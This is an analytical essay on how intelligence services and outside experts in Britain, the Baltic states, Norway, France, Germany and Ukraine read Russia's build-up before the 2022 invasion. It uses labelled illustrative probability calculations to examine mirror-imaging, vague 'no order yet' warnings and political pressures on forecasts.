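Suppose, with invented figures, that a doubter puts the chance of an invasion at 20 per cent, or odds of one to four. The Americans then warn him. They have warned before eight in ten real attacks and in two in ten crises that came to nothing, so their warning multiplies the odds by four and raises the chance to 50 per cent. If a second agency has an equally good record and entirely separate sources, its warning multiplies the odds by four again, raising the chance to 80 per cent. But suppose the second agency reads the same files and, once the Americans have warned, agrees with them 95 per cent of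 the time when an attack is coming and 90 per cent when it isn't. Its agreement then raises the chance only from 50 per cent to about 51.

Britain was somewhere between these two cases. Its analysts could catch a mistake in reasoning, and the doubts in London suggest that they examined the American view seriously. GCHQ and MI6 may also have had their own sources on Putin's intentions, but outsiders cannot tell, and an ally briefed by both countries could not easily tell either. If the Russian plan had been a forgery, British analysts reading the same copy might well have believed it too. The two countries had both been wrong about Iraq's weapons, and in 2022 they both wrongly expected Russia to win quickly.

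The evidence of Russia's capability did not have this weakness. Anyone could check the build-up using commercial satellite images and social media posts, and Hockenhull later described such open sources as a screen onto which analysts could project their assessments of Russia's intentions and capability. But the sceptical governments accepted that the troops were there and questioned what they were for. The best evidence about that came from the sources that Washington and London shared.

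Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had long experience of Russia, which had occupied them for most of the Soviet period. Sweijs and colleagues quote the Polish prime minister as saying that few in Europe understood the value of security and alliances as Poland did. Such a history can make a government quick to recognise a threat and also quick to see one that isn't there. Suppose a Baltic government warns its allies before nine in ten attacks, but also in six in ten cases where no attack follows. If the allies already think an attack is 50 per cent likely, a warning should raise their estimate only to 60 per cent. Being told not to worry would be far more informative and should lower it to 20 per cent, because the government stays calm before only one attack in ten.

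These governments also had not formed their views in isolation, since Avril Haines had briefed NATO allies in November. The best sign that the Estonian service made its own judgment is that Marran disagreed with Washington about Kyiv. Sweijs and colleagues place the Baltic states among the allies that shared American fears of a full-scale invasion, but Marran thought a smaller attack more likely, so his service backed the American view of Russia's readiness fully and the American view of Russia's aims only partly.

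Norway's ministers had been inclined to reassure, so their change of mind should count for more than a warning from a government that already feared the worst. The intelligence service was more inclined to warn because its job, as Stensønes wrote in his foreword, was to look at threats and not at possibilities for cooperation with other countries. But Huitfeldt gave her warning when the Americans and other allies were already saying the same thing, and it is unclear how much of it rested on Norwegian evidence.

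## France: the same troop counts, the opposite forecast

French military intelligence saw much the same Russian troop build-up as the Americans and the British. General Jacques Langlade de Montgros took over the Direction du renseignement militaire (DRM), which serves the chief of the defence staff and French forces in the field, after the invasion. He told a parliamentary committee in April 2023 that the DRM had followed the Russian forces around Ukraine for more than a year before they attacked (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2023). *Diplomacy at All Costs*, the French chapter of a Hague Centre study (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025), quotes a senior foreign ministry official as saying that Paris had "seen exactly the same thing" as Washington.

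Shortly after the invasion, General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had correctly predicted an attack. Euronews' *French military intelligence chief leaves job over Ukraine war failures* (2022) quotes him as saying that the French services had thought conquering Ukraine "would have a monstrous cost" and that the Russians had other options for toppling Zelensky.

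### How Paris read the build-up

In April 2021 French officials assumed that Russia was pressing Ukraine to carry out its side of the Minsk agreements, the Donbas peace accords that France and Germany had helped negotiate. They continued to see the troop build-up as coercive diplomacy. According to Sweijs and colleagues, officials worried far more that Putin would undermine Ukraine from within, through economic pressure, infiltration or oligarchs hostile to Zelensky, than that he would launch an all-out invasion. One official said they had considered this "the worst way to go for him".

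Putin's July essay made some people in Paris more suspicious. When they raised it with American officials in late August and early September, the Americans did not seem especially worried, which reassured some of the French. By mid-October the Americans had changed their minds.

As the crisis grew, French defence officials ran several wargames with civilian experts on Russia and Ukraine. The experts all thought a large-scale invasion very unlikely because Russia would not be able to install a puppet government in Kyiv. Russia tried to install one anyway, but failed as they had predicted.

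French intelligence reports made a similar case. They described an invasion of so large a country as very costly and risky, and at first they also described the troops as unready for intense fighting. Some officials thought the force was too small to occupy Ukraine and expected Russia to have limited territorial aims at most. In January 2022, the Americans and British shared intelligence showing that Russia had the capabilities for a large offensive, and French assessments of the Russian army changed sharply. One senior officer recalled thinking that Russia would need only a few days to control all of Ukraine, because he expected it to follow Western doctrine and open with huge strikes.

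The forecast stayed the same. The officer said that in February the French still thought the human and economic toll of a war would be too high for Putin. Until January they could argue that Russia would struggle to win. Once they expected it to win in days, their argument had to rest on what would follow a victory, such as occupation and sanctions. A forecast may still be correct after losing one of its main supports, but the French had good reason to rebuild the argument from the start. Keeping the forecast without doing so looks like what Nicoll called perseveration.

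### The argument and its weak step

The French reasoning was a respectable argument, and it can be set out in five lines:

1. Conquering Ukraine would cost Russia far more than it would gain.
2. Russia had cheaper ways to get much of what it wanted.
3. Putin saw the costs and the alternatives as Paris saw them.
4. Putin would choose the option with the best balance of gains against costs and risks.
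5. Therefore Putin would probably not try to conquer Ukraine.

Burkhard mentioned only the cost of the war and Russia's other options. The argument also needs the two claims about Putin, because a leader can still start a ruinous war if he expects it to cost little.

The French prediction of heavy Russian losses has held up well. Gustafson and colleagues cite US officials who by August 2023 put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. It is less clear that the reasoning behind the prediction was right. Langlade de Montgros said the DRM had taken the capabilities of Ukraine's forces into account when it estimated Russia's losses. But much of the loss came from Ukrainian resistance, and officials elsewhere in the French system told the Hague researchers that they had expected Ukraine's defence to fail and had not foreseen how hard Ukrainians would resist.

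The claim that Russia had easier options than invasion depends on who is judging them. A defence ministry official said that Russia could already achieve many of its ambitions through hybrid warfare, meaning pressure and covert action short of open war. That was a fair view from Paris, but Burns thought Putin was persuading himself that time was running out, and eight years of such pressure had not stopped Ukraine from moving towards the West.

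The clearest flaw in the argument is its assumption that Putin saw the costs as Paris did, an error known as mirror-imaging. A senior foreign ministry official admitted this error in an interview for *The Effect of Psychological Biases* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025). He said that the invasion made no sense, as more than a thousand days of war had confirmed, but that the mistake was to think "that our rationality was exactly the same as Putin's".

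Besides imagining themselves in Putin's place, the French drew on Russia's record. They believed the 2014 crisis had taught Moscow that large conventional forces were a poor way to get what it wanted. A foreign ministry official now thinks Moscow probably drew a different lesson, that the West would not do much if Russia went further. Both sides had the same record, so studying it more closely would not have settled which lesson Putin had taken from it.

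The DRM made a similar mistake about timing, treating what a careful commander ought to do as a forecast of what Russia would do. According to Gustafson and colleagues, the service held that if Russia attacked at all, it would wait for favourable weather. Waiting would have been sensible, because the unfrozen ground hampered the Russian columns.

An analyst can guard against this by giving the doubtful assumption a probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a full-scale invasion is 5 per cent if Putin expects heavy losses, as Paris does, and 70 per cent if he expects an easy victory. An analyst who assumes the first case will report 5 per cent. One who is only 60 per cent sure of it should report 31 per cent (0.6 × 5 plus 0.4 × 70), and 28 of those 31 points come from the case that the French argument left out.

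### Macron's talks with Putin

Macron had argued since 2019 that pushing Russia away from Europe was a major strategic error. He inherited a Russia policy of "dialogue and firmness" and, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *France's Eastern Zeitenwende?*, leaned more towards dialogue. But France also showed some firmness. Its foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, warned late in 2021 of "massive strategic consequences" if Russia violated Ukraine's territory, and France helped to prepare sanctions. Threatening sanctions relied on the same assumption as France's forecast, that Putin would weigh the consequences and hold back.

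After meeting in Moscow on 7 February, Macron and Putin suggested at their press conference that they had made progress, but they offered no solution. On 20 February Macron announced that he had persuaded Putin and Biden to meet. Putin recognised the two separatist republics the next day, and Blinken then called off his planned talks with the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov.

These talks don't prove that Macron doubted Russia would invade. A senior foreign ministry official denied to Sweijs and colleagues that they reflected such doubt, saying that France wanted to find a way out and to exhaust every diplomatic tool. The explanation is reasonable, since a president who thought war 80 per cent likely would still have good reason to try to prevent it.

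The talks did affect what the French believed, though. One senior officer said they had trusted what Russian officials told them through diplomatic channels, and he admitted to "a certain naivety". He also thought that some Russian diplomats had believed there would be no large-scale invasion. He may well be right, since even field commanders had not received the war plan by mid-February. But an honest denial from a diplomat who doesn't know the plan contains no information about it, and his honesty makes the denial more persuasive. French diplomats were also absorbed in the Minsk negotiations, and one said they had concentrated on what Russia might do in that process.

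The forecast shaped what France did for Ukraine. Unlike Britain, France sent no weapons before the invasion. A defence ministry official said that military aid would probably have been central if France had expected a large war of attrition, but officials did not agree that such a war was the most likely outcome. Others thought that Ukraine could not hold out in any case, or that the little aid France could send would give Putin a pretext.

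### The experts who agreed with Paris

Many experts outside government agreed with French officials. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed prominent forecasts from late 2021 until the invasion, mostly in English, with a few by Russian experts. The forecasters included scholars of how wars start, think-tank specialists in military affairs, and specialists on Russia and Eastern Europe. According to the great majority of these forecasts, an all-out invasion was improbable, and many cited the harm it would do to Russia as the reason.

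A team writing for the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, weighed the risks and costs Putin would face and forecast that he was "very unlikely to launch an invasion". Samuel Greene and Graeme Robertson, two leading scholars of Russia, argued that he tended to avoid risks of this kind. In Moscow, Victor Mironenko, who headed a centre for Ukrainian research at the Russian Academy of Sciences, thought Ukraine would become another Afghanistan. Most of the forecasters also predicted severe economic damage. Several expected sanctions, casualties and isolation to erode Putin's support at home, so that a leader who wanted to stay in power would avoid the war.

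These experts were right that invading would do Russia enormous harm. Driedger and Polianskii add that the Russian government had plenty of information suggesting this. The milder sanctions imposed since 2014 had already cost Russia an estimated 2.5 to 3 per cent of GDP a year. Driedger and Polianskii find that the forecasts left out two things.

One is risk acceptance, which means preferring a gamble to a certain outcome that is worth the same on average. In separate work, Driedger found that the Russian government accepted more risk with each operation, from Georgia in 2008 through Crimea and eastern Ukraine to the invasion of 2022. Part of this evidence comes from hindsight, because the invasion is itself the riskiest operation in the series. Driedger and Polianskii acknowledge that nobody had measured the trend before 2022.

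The other is misplaced certainty, the belief that events are more predictable, risks smaller and rewards greater than they are. It can come from a leader's own biases or from subordinates who tell him what he wants to hear, and Russian officials who defected have described such a system. Russia left large reserves in Western institutions when it invaded, and governments promptly froze them. Lavrov said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. Moscow had some grounds for optimism, because the sanctions after 2014 had largely spared oil and gas. Polianskii argues in a later article, *Inside Vladimir Putin's Hall of Mirrors*, that Russian leaders thought they had the upper hand over the West and expected it to stand down.

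An example with invented values shows how the two factors work. In it, Putin values a quick victory at +100, a long war at −200, and staying at peace at −20, because Ukraine would go on drifting westwards. Attacking then has a higher average value than peace if the chance of a quick victory is above 60 per cent. An observer who puts that chance at 30 per cent calculates an average of −110 for attacking and forecasts peace. If misplaced certainty leads Putin to put it at 80 per cent, his average is +40 and he attacks. Risk acceptance lowers the chance he needs. At 50 per cent the average is −50, worse than peace, but a leader drawn to gambles might still attack for the chance of +100.

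Driedger and Polianskii argue that the forecasters put the wrong beliefs and the wrong attitude to risk into their cost-benefit reasoning. They deny that the method itself was at fault, because the observer and Putin both use it here, but they accept that it may miss some motives, such as anger or a feeling that an attack was the fitting answer to Western policy.

Their defence is sound, but it means the method is of little use for forecasting unless the analyst has separate evidence of Putin's beliefs, for example from secret sources.

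Experts without such sources had reasons to expect Russia to be cautious. Well-established research showed that Russia's elite was busy enriching itself, that the government put its own survival first, and that it often chose covert methods to avoid the losses a war would bring. The poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England might have been reckless, but it could also have been calculated and brazen.

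Some forecasters noticed how much depended on Putin's beliefs. Henry Hale, a specialist in Russian public opinion, suggested that war might not come if "Putin understands all this, as one hopes he does". As Driedger and Polianskii point out, forecasts with such caveats fared better than confident ones, but a condition like Hale's is of limited use to a minister unless the forecaster also says how likely it is to hold. Driedger and Polianskii do not accuse anyone of bad work, and they include themselves among those who were wrong, having thought a full-scale invasion unlikely largely because of its costs.

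### General Vidaud's removal, and the case for the defence

The DRM changed its mind on the evening before the attack, after NATO allies passed it new intelligence, according to Gustafson and colleagues. Its director, General Eric Vidaud, lost his post at the end of March after seven months. Euronews cites a report from the armed forces ministry that blamed him for "insufficient briefings" and a failure to master his subject, and another account that attributed his departure to a reorganisation. *L'Opinion*, cited by The Independent, reported that his superiors told him to leave by the summer and he chose to go at once. The Spectator wrote that the agencies more widely had "performed terribly".

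The service's defenders replied that Vidaud's job was to provide military intelligence on operations and "not on premeditation". A military source said the DRM had concluded that Russia had the means to invade, and that events had proved it right. A year later, Langlade de Montgros told the Assemblée nationale that events had largely borne out the DRM's analysis of Russian capabilities and the war's cost, and that judging political intent was not its mission. Intelligence on political decisions is the job of the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service.

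Gustafson and colleagues agree that a simple verdict of failure would be unfair, and they note that Burkhard had described an invasion as one of the options under consideration. The DRM had also spent years prioritising counterterrorism in Africa, for which Vidaud was not responsible. A senior officer told the Hague researchers that this left the French services ill-prepared to analyse such a build-up.

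But this defence is only partly convincing. Saying that the Russians had better options is a claim about what Putin would choose, so at least one French service was judging his intent. Langlade de Montgros told the committee that anticipating events six to 24 months ahead was part of his work. And if the DRM did confine itself to capability and cost, someone else had to combine its findings with evidence of what Putin believed. Otherwise, a minister who read that the war would be ruinous would naturally conclude that it wouldn't happen. Langlade de Montgros did not tell the committee what the DGSE had concluded about Putin, but he did say that he needed many more Russian speakers than his predecessors had five years earlier.

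## Germany: a late warning that left Russia's decision open

Bruno Kahl, who then ran Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), told a parliamentary hearing in October 2022 that the BND had judged Putin's intention correctly and had "warned for years". Defenders of French military intelligence, by contrast, argued that judging Putin's intentions was not its job. Ten months after Kahl's testimony, Robert Habeck, the vice chancellor, complained that the BND had presented the Russian build-up as an exercise. Neither man's account quite matches what the BND said in the weeks before the invasion.

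### The BND's statements before the attack

The United States and Britain shared alarming intelligence with Berlin from December 2021, but German agencies and ministers drew a milder conclusion from it. On 28 January 2022 Bruno Kahl, Germany's foreign intelligence chief, told Reuters that Russia was prepared to attack Ukraine but that he believed "the decision to attack has not yet been made" (Rinke, *Germany's spy chief says Moscow has yet to make final decision*, 2022). He said the crisis could develop in thousands of ways, which according to Gustafson and colleagues ranged from continued support for the separatists to destabilising the government in Kyiv.

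The US government was also saying that Putin had not decided. But Biden had by then publicly predicted an invasion, so the American caveat came with a forecast, while Kahl's came with a very long list of possibilities.

The next publicly known BND assessment dates from 16 February, the day after Chancellor Olaf Scholz met Putin in Moscow. The BND told the German parliament's defence committee that Russia was militarily ready to attack at any time but had not yet given the order. Michaels (2024) cites a *Der Spiegel* report for this in *Caught off guard?*, a study of German warnings before the war. She concludes that the BND warned later than other Western services about Russia's growing capability and seemed less confident about Putin's intention.

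A week later, Kahl arrived in Kyiv on 23 February for talks with Ukrainian intelligence, and he was still there when the attack began early the next morning. Berlin had ordered its ambassador home only the evening before. Press reports said special forces had rescued Kahl, and one senior politician was reluctant to trust a service "that allowed its own boss to get stranded in a war zone".

Hoff (2026), in *German Intelligence Toughens Up*, defends Kahl's trip. Days earlier, at the Munich Security Conference, Kahl had talked to American and British intelligence chiefs who were convinced that Putin would strike soon. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, had invited him as soon as possible, and Kahl knew the risk but went to send a signal. He stayed behind to secure the embassy and destroy documents, then left in a five-car convoy that took 36 hours to reach the Polish border.

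The trip proves little about what the BND believed. Kahl could have gone because he had ruled out an attack on Kyiv, or because he thought one was likely and judged the visit worth the danger. He probably did not expect the attack that night, but the Americans had also got the date wrong more than once.

### Kahl's account and Habeck's

According to DW, Kahl said in May 2023 that the BND had known about two weeks before 24 February that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion. He conceded that American and British intelligence had been a "little more courageous". He said they had got the timing right after getting it wrong before.

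According to Brussels Signal's *Minister slams own intelligence services for failing to predict invasion of Ukraine* (2023), Habeck told the journalist Stephan Lamby that the BND had called the troop movements an "exercise" and said the worst would not come. Ukrainska Pravda's *German Vice Chancellor criticises German intelligence for incorrect predictions* (2023) quotes him contrasting the British and American services with "other intelligence services" that spoke only of training, and interprets this as a reference to the BND.

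Habeck took office on 8 December 2021, and he may well be right if he was remembering a BND briefing from that month. But by 28 January Kahl had told a news agency that Russia was prepared to attack, so the BND had dropped the idea of a harmless exercise by then, at least in public.

Kahl's claim is harder to reconcile with the record. It implies that the BND became sure around 10 February, but six days later the service told the defence committee that Russia had not given the order to invade. That could have been true even if the BND expected an invasion, but in the published account it did not say that it expected one. Gustafson and colleagues also cite a report by the journalist Franklin Foer that, shortly before the attack, Kahl told Burns an invasion "was not going to happen". Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice president of the BND, says in Ukrinform's *All Western intelligence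 agencies underestimate Ukrainian resistance* that most European services, including Germany's, did not expect a full-scale invasion with an advance on Kyiv.

The government did not act as if it had received a confident warning either. A senior German official told Sweijs and colleagues that the government prepared a statement on 21 February in case Russia attacked after all. Perhaps the BND was surer than its briefings suggested, or perhaps ministers heard a clear warning and ignored it. Kahl may also remember being more certain than he was. He complained in October 2022 that people had dismissed the BND's warnings as "fearmongering and pomposity", but it is unclear whether he meant warnings about this attack or more general ones about Russia.

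The BND's written assessments from February could probably settle the matter, but they are secret. When members of the Bundestag asked written questions about the crisis in early 2022, the government filed one of its answers in parliament's secrecy office. In the published part of its response, it expressed great concern and urged Russia to be open about its military activities and accept offers of dialogue.

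Habeck also had his own record to defend. Before the invasion he had said that Russia knew painful sanctions were ready, so he too had relied on Putin weighing the consequences. No other member of the government has publicly repeated his accusation. He also blamed the intelligence services for predicting that Putin would occupy all of Ukraine within 24 to 48 hours, and said this forecast held up German deliveries for two days. This is plausible, since Berlin agreed to send weapons on 26 February, two days after the invasion began, but it had already been refusing to send any for months as a matter of policy.

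### Ready to attack, no order yet

The BND's statement to the committee on 16 February was a poor warning, though it was probably accurate. American intelligence had indicated only days earlier that Putin was still deciding when to send in his troops.

Once troops are in position, the order to attack can be given just hours beforehand, as Grabo observed. A report that there is no order yet is therefore true on nearly every day before an attack, and throughout a bluff. Suppose a service checks on each of the 30 days before a possible attack, and any order would come on the last of them. It will find no order on the first 29 days whether or not an attack is coming, so those findings should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. But people tend to find "not yet decided" reassuring.

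The judgement that Russia was ready to attack was more informative, because a government that is only bluffing can often stop short of full readiness. But Kahl had said as much in January. Michaels adopts a definition under which a warning must at least make a claim about future harm. The reported statement hardly qualifies, since it describes only the situation on 16 February. The BND may have told the committee more than *Der Spiegel* learned.

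Ministers also needed to know how likely an attack was, because precautions differ in cost. The action threshold is the probability above which preparing costs less than the loss it is expected to avert. Suppose, with invented figures, that closing an embassy early costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50 if war came. The threshold is then 2 per cent. If halting a gas pipeline costs 40 and would avert a loss of 100, its threshold is 40 per cent. A minister who hears that the risk of war is 30 per cent should close the embassy but not halt the pipeline. If he hears only that Russia could attack but has not ordered an attack, he can't compare the risk with either threshold and will probably rely on what he already believed.

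Officials in Berlin believed that Putin would stop short of war. The senior official recalled a "10% doubt", apparently meaning that they put the chance of an invasion at about one in ten, and said the government had still prepared for one. Most of the preparations were economic. Estonia's intelligence service had published an assessment very similar to the BND's the day before the BND's briefing. But the Estonian government already feared the worst, so it did not need its service to settle whether Putin intended to invade.

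A service without good sources on Putin should not pretend to know his mind, but the BND could still have given a rough probability and said how weak the evidence was. Kahl's remark about courage suggests that the BND was less willing than its allies to risk a false alarm.

### What experts outside government wrote

Germany had advice from outside experts as well as from the BND. Michaels examined what these experts wrote about Russia and Ukraine between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022. She relied mainly on texts from the time because people interviewed after an invasion may misremember what they expected. She also interviewed six experts and four policymakers for background.

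The study covers four institutes. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) and the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) are long-established think tanks. Zentrum Liberale Moderne (LibMod), which does more advocacy, and the more scholarly Centre for East European and International Studies are newer. Michaels also included four academics prominent in the public debate. She found 220 items from the institutes and 105 from the academics, then removed irrelevant or paywalled pieces, most academic articles, and all video and audio. She assessed whether the warnings were timely, accurate and convincing. To count as convincing, a warning had to show why events mattered and clearly state the likelihood and harm.

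Michaels finds that the great majority met all three tests. On 15 November Carlo Masala, of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, thought Russia would probably invade. In late November André Härtel of SWP wrote that the build-up was more than sabre-rattling and that the West should take the risk of a large attack seriously. Gustav Gressel, writing for LibMod on 21 December, thought Russia could launch a large-scale invasion in January or February. He also expected Moscow to underestimate Ukraine's will to resist, a mistake that American intelligence was making too.

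The BND's briefing is best compared with an article that Margarete Klein of SWP published the same day, 16 February. Klein did not know whether Putin had given an order, but she judged from open sources that an invasion beyond the Donbas was likely and imminent. She pointed to increased disinformation and cyberattacks, exercises that had prepared Russian forces for intense fighting, and the support units that had joined the build-up since late December. She also argued that Moscow might not think a limited attack enough to stop Ukraine's turn to the West.

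These experts were right that Ukraine was in danger, but several misjudged how large the attack would be, so calling most of their warnings highly accurate is a little generous. On 16 December Dumitru Minzarari of SWP expected Russia to attack if the West refused its demands, but he thought the risk of a large conventional invasion was very small. In January Klein herself thought the most likely outcome was an open invasion of the Donbas. As late as 18 February Stefan Meister of DGAP expected Russia to attack from the Donbas and take the south.

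Michaels reconstructs warnings, so her study shows how good they were but not what share of German commentary they made up. She left out academics who commented mostly on air, such as Johannes Varwick, who took a more conciliatory line and had good connections among policymakers. This rule is reasonable, and she says she did not exclude anyone for their conclusions, but a minister who watched television could have formed a different impression of expert opinion from the one her study gives.

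Driedger and Polianskii, by contrast, found that most prominent forecasts, mainly in English, called an all-out invasion improbable. Part of the difference may come from who is in each sample, but the two studies also measure different things. If an expert put the chance of an invasion at 30 per cent and urged the government to prepare, Driedger and Polianskii would count that as a forecast of no invasion, while Michaels could count it as a good warning. Her interviews suggest that this happened often. Most of the experts she spoke to thought or hoped until the end that a large-scale invasion would be too damaging for Moscow, though many of them had warned that it could happen.

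### Why the message was unwelcome

Experts whom policymakers had sometimes consulted told Michaels that the government had little interest in discussing a large-scale attack. Scholz's coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Liberals, Germany's first with three parties, took office while officials were still absorbing the fall of Kabul in August. German officials also consult outside experts less regularly than American and British officials do, and the experts were so busy with other work that some turned down requests for advice.

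Many of the warnings came with demands that Berlin arm Ukraine, prepare sanctions early or abandon its Russia policy. Michaels regards such demands as a strength because they specify what a government should do. They could also make a warning easier to dismiss, because a minister who rejected the recommended policy could suspect that the forecast was there to support it, especially if the author had wanted that policy for years.

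One demand was to halt Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Construction finished in September 2021, and the pipeline needed only certification. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's natural gas imports in 2020. Accepting that an invasion was likely would have made it hard for the government to justify opening the pipeline. The senior official told Sweijs and colleagues that there was "a very strong economic lobby", particularly on gas. They suggest that this pressure may have encouraged officials to dismiss the possibility of a full-scale invasion. They do not show that it changed any assessment, and France reached the same forecast with less trade at stake.

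German governments believed in negotiating with Russia before the pipeline existed. Under a policy of *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade, they hoped that economic ties would make Russia a responsible partner. Germany and France were also mediating between Russia and Ukraine in the Normandy format, four-way talks about the Donbas. German officials therefore tended to see Putin's moves as part of the bargaining. Nils Schmidt, a spokesman for Scholz's Social Democrats, argued that a mediator should not arm one side. Germany sent Ukraine 5,000 helmets and delayed approval for Estonia to pass on German-made howitzers.

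In the second week of February, Normandy negotiators met in Berlin for nine hours and could not agree on a joint statement. Scholz still went to Moscow on 15 February, and left believing that Russia had assured him it would withdraw troops. The next day, the BND reported that Moscow had not given the order to invade. Scholz hoped to talk Putin out of a war and could easily have taken the report as a reason to keep trying. Most of the outside experts thought the West should take Putin at his word. At the Munich conference on 19 February, Scholz said that taking Putin at his word left no reason for optimism and added, "I refuse doing that". His government suspended the certification of Nord Stream 2 on 22 February, and even then many German politicians and businesses objected.

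## Ukraine: an attack expected in the east, and the price of preparing openly

Kyrylo Budanov, the Ukrainian military intelligence chief who invited Kahl to Kyiv, had publicly predicted a large Russian attack three months earlier. Ukraine's General Staff, which plans the country's defence, also expected fighting but thought the main attack would come in the Donbas. President Zelensky and the people around him thought Russia was mostly trying to frighten them. The General Staff's mistake left Kyiv thinly defended, and Zelensky's doubts delayed mobilisation and left civilians unprepared.

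### Why the planners looked east

The most detailed account of the planning is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. It relies on data from the Ukrainian General Staff, much of it still secret, so RUSI calls it "testimony" rather than an academic study. The generals had reputations to protect, and the account attributes the wrong forecast to Ukraine's intelligence community. But it also shows how badly the General Staff had placed its troops, and the generals had no obvious reason to exaggerate that.

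Until a few days before the invasion, Ukrainian intelligence thought Russia would most likely spend months destabilising the country politically and then attack in early summer. The most dangerous course it listed was an intense offensive in late February. In both cases it expected the main effort in the Donbas. Preparing for the most dangerous course as well as the most likely one is sensible, but it protects a country only if the list includes a course at least as dangerous as the enemy's real plan.

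The Russian force north of Kyiv looked too small to surround and take the city, and the ground there was bad for a large attack. Ukrainian planners concluded that it was a diversion meant to pull brigades away from the Donbas. They thought that moving troops north to meet it would leave Kyiv more exposed to an attack from the east.

Intercepted communications seemed to confirm this. Russian soldiers in the Gomel region of Belarus, north of Kyiv, did not believe they were going to war and were not preparing for heavy fighting. Meanwhile, Western partners were passing on high-level Russian discussions that pointed to an attack on Kyiv. Because the units that would have to fight were not getting ready, the Ukrainians decided that the high-level talk was part of an influence campaign.

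The Kremlin had hidden the plan even from deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff until days before the invasion, and field units got their orders only hours before they crossed the border. How much the soldiers' ignorance should have reassured Kyiv depends on how often attackers hide their plans from their own troops. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst puts the chance of an attack on Kyiv at 20 per cent, and that soldiers are unaware of any planned attack in nine in ten bluffs. If they are also unaware before one in ten real attacks, their ignorance lowers the chance to about 3 per cent. If a secretive government keeps them unaware before six in ten real attacks, the chance falls only to about 14 per cent.

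Budanov later offered an explanation for why Kyiv and Washington disagreed. *The day before the war*, Korotunenko's 2025 reconstruction based on three books by Western journalists, reports him as saying that the Americans were intercepting senior officials' communications and so knew what Russian generals were telling Putin. He said Ukraine's sources were lower down in the Russian military and knew that Putin was hearing lies. An analyst with only the American sources would expect Russia to attack and win, while one with only the Ukrainian sources would doubt that an army in the state they described was about to attack. Budanov's explanation flatters both services, but it fits the General Staff's account of the intercepts.

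Ukrainian specialists outside the government also saw that the Russian force was weak. On 24 January 2022 a group of military experts wrote that an attempt to take most or all of the country would be "an adventure with no chance of success", according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times, *The World Missed the Warning of 2014 Ukraine Invasion*. They were right that it would fail but, like the French, had no evidence that Putin expected it to fail.

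### Budanov's warning in November 2021

On 21 November 2021 Budanov told the *Military Times* that Russia would probably attack in late January or early February, and that the attack would be far more devastating than anything since 2014. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's defense intelligence chief*, he expected air strikes, artillery and armour first, followed by airborne assaults in the east, landings from the sea at Odesa and Mariupol, and a smaller invasion through Belarus.

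He was about three weeks early, which is good for a forecast made three months ahead. He got the scale roughly right but the main direction wrong, because Russia's main effort came from Belarus. So even the clearest public warning from a Ukrainian official gave the General Staff no reason to move brigades north.

Budanov's forecast was probably not wholly independent of the American one, because foreign intelligence services had already warned Ukraine of a large assault. That same month, Espreso reports, a State Department official greeted the foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, and Zelensky's chief of staff with "Guys, dig the trenches!" and had to explain that he was serious.

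### What the president believed

Zelensky was more doubtful than the planners, and was not sure that a large attack was coming anywhere. He thought Russia had too few soldiers to occupy Kyiv. According to Korotunenko, he also considered Putin cold-blooded and cautious, and thought only a madman would shell a city that Putin called the mother of Russian cities. He expected Russians to protest if their government invaded. European leaders in touch with Putin encouraged Zelensky to think the Americans were exaggerating. When Biden told Zelensky that Kyiv was the likely target, he reportedly answered that the Russians were not going to invade. Gustafson and colleagues report that a close adviser on intelligence thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

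On 19 February Zelensky met the US vice president, Kamala Harris, in Munich. She told him Russia would attack within days, perhaps minutes. "They threaten us, they intimidate us," he replied. "They always do that." Recent history supported this view. Russia had threatened Ukraine for eight years, the build-up of spring 2021 had ended without an invasion, and 16 February, the date Biden had given European leaders, had passed three days earlier.

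In Munich the two governments also disagreed about something satellites could check, the number of Russian troops in Belarus. The Americans said 40,000, while Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, said fewer than 10,000. Harris's adviser Philip Gordon showed the Ukrainians satellite images but did not persuade them. Zelensky's misjudgment of Putin's intent is understandable, but his government's low count of the troops nearest Kyiv is much harder to defend.

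### "I would have been losing $7 billion a month"

Six months into the war, Zelensky told the *Washington Post* why he had played down the threat. In Isabelle Khurshudyan's *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky* (2022), he says some people had wanted him to tell Ukrainians to put money aside and store food. If he had, he says, he would have been losing $7 billion a month since October 2021, and when the Russians did attack "they would have taken us in three days".

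In his account, a warning from the president would have set off a panic, and "during chaos, people flee the country". Savers would have moved their money abroad and the currency would have fallen, at the start of a heating season for which Ukraine was already short of energy. The government had no serious financial programmes to cover the gap, so it would have faced what he called a political war inside the country. Russia would then have attacked a state that was already collapsing. He was convinced Moscow wanted this, and said he had felt it was preparing Ukraine for "a soft surrender".

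This fits what his intelligence services were telling him. If the most likely Russian plan was a long campaign of destabilisation, a president who alarmed the public would be helping Moscow. But Russia did little to destabilise Ukraine before it attacked. Its planners relied on speed, partly because a long campaign beforehand would have lost them the element of surprise.

Money was already leaving Ukraine. In January Zelensky asked Biden to "calm down the messaging" because talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets. Gustafson and colleagues estimate the damage at more than 15 billion dollars. Zelensky also asked Burns to stop speaking openly about an attack. That winter, the hryvnia (Ukraine's currency) and Zelensky's approval rating both fell sharply.

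He gave the *Post* two answers about what he had believed. Explaining why he had asked for weapons, he said "we believed there will be an invasion". Asked whether he personally had believed a full-scale war was coming, he said, "how can you believe this?", and added that nobody had imagined Russians would torture people. He may have expected some kind of attack but not this one. Still, his statements at the time suggest that he thought the war unlikely and a financial crisis nearly certain, which made silence an easy choice. His fear of panic may also have made the warnings harder for him to accept.

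### What Kyiv did before 24 February

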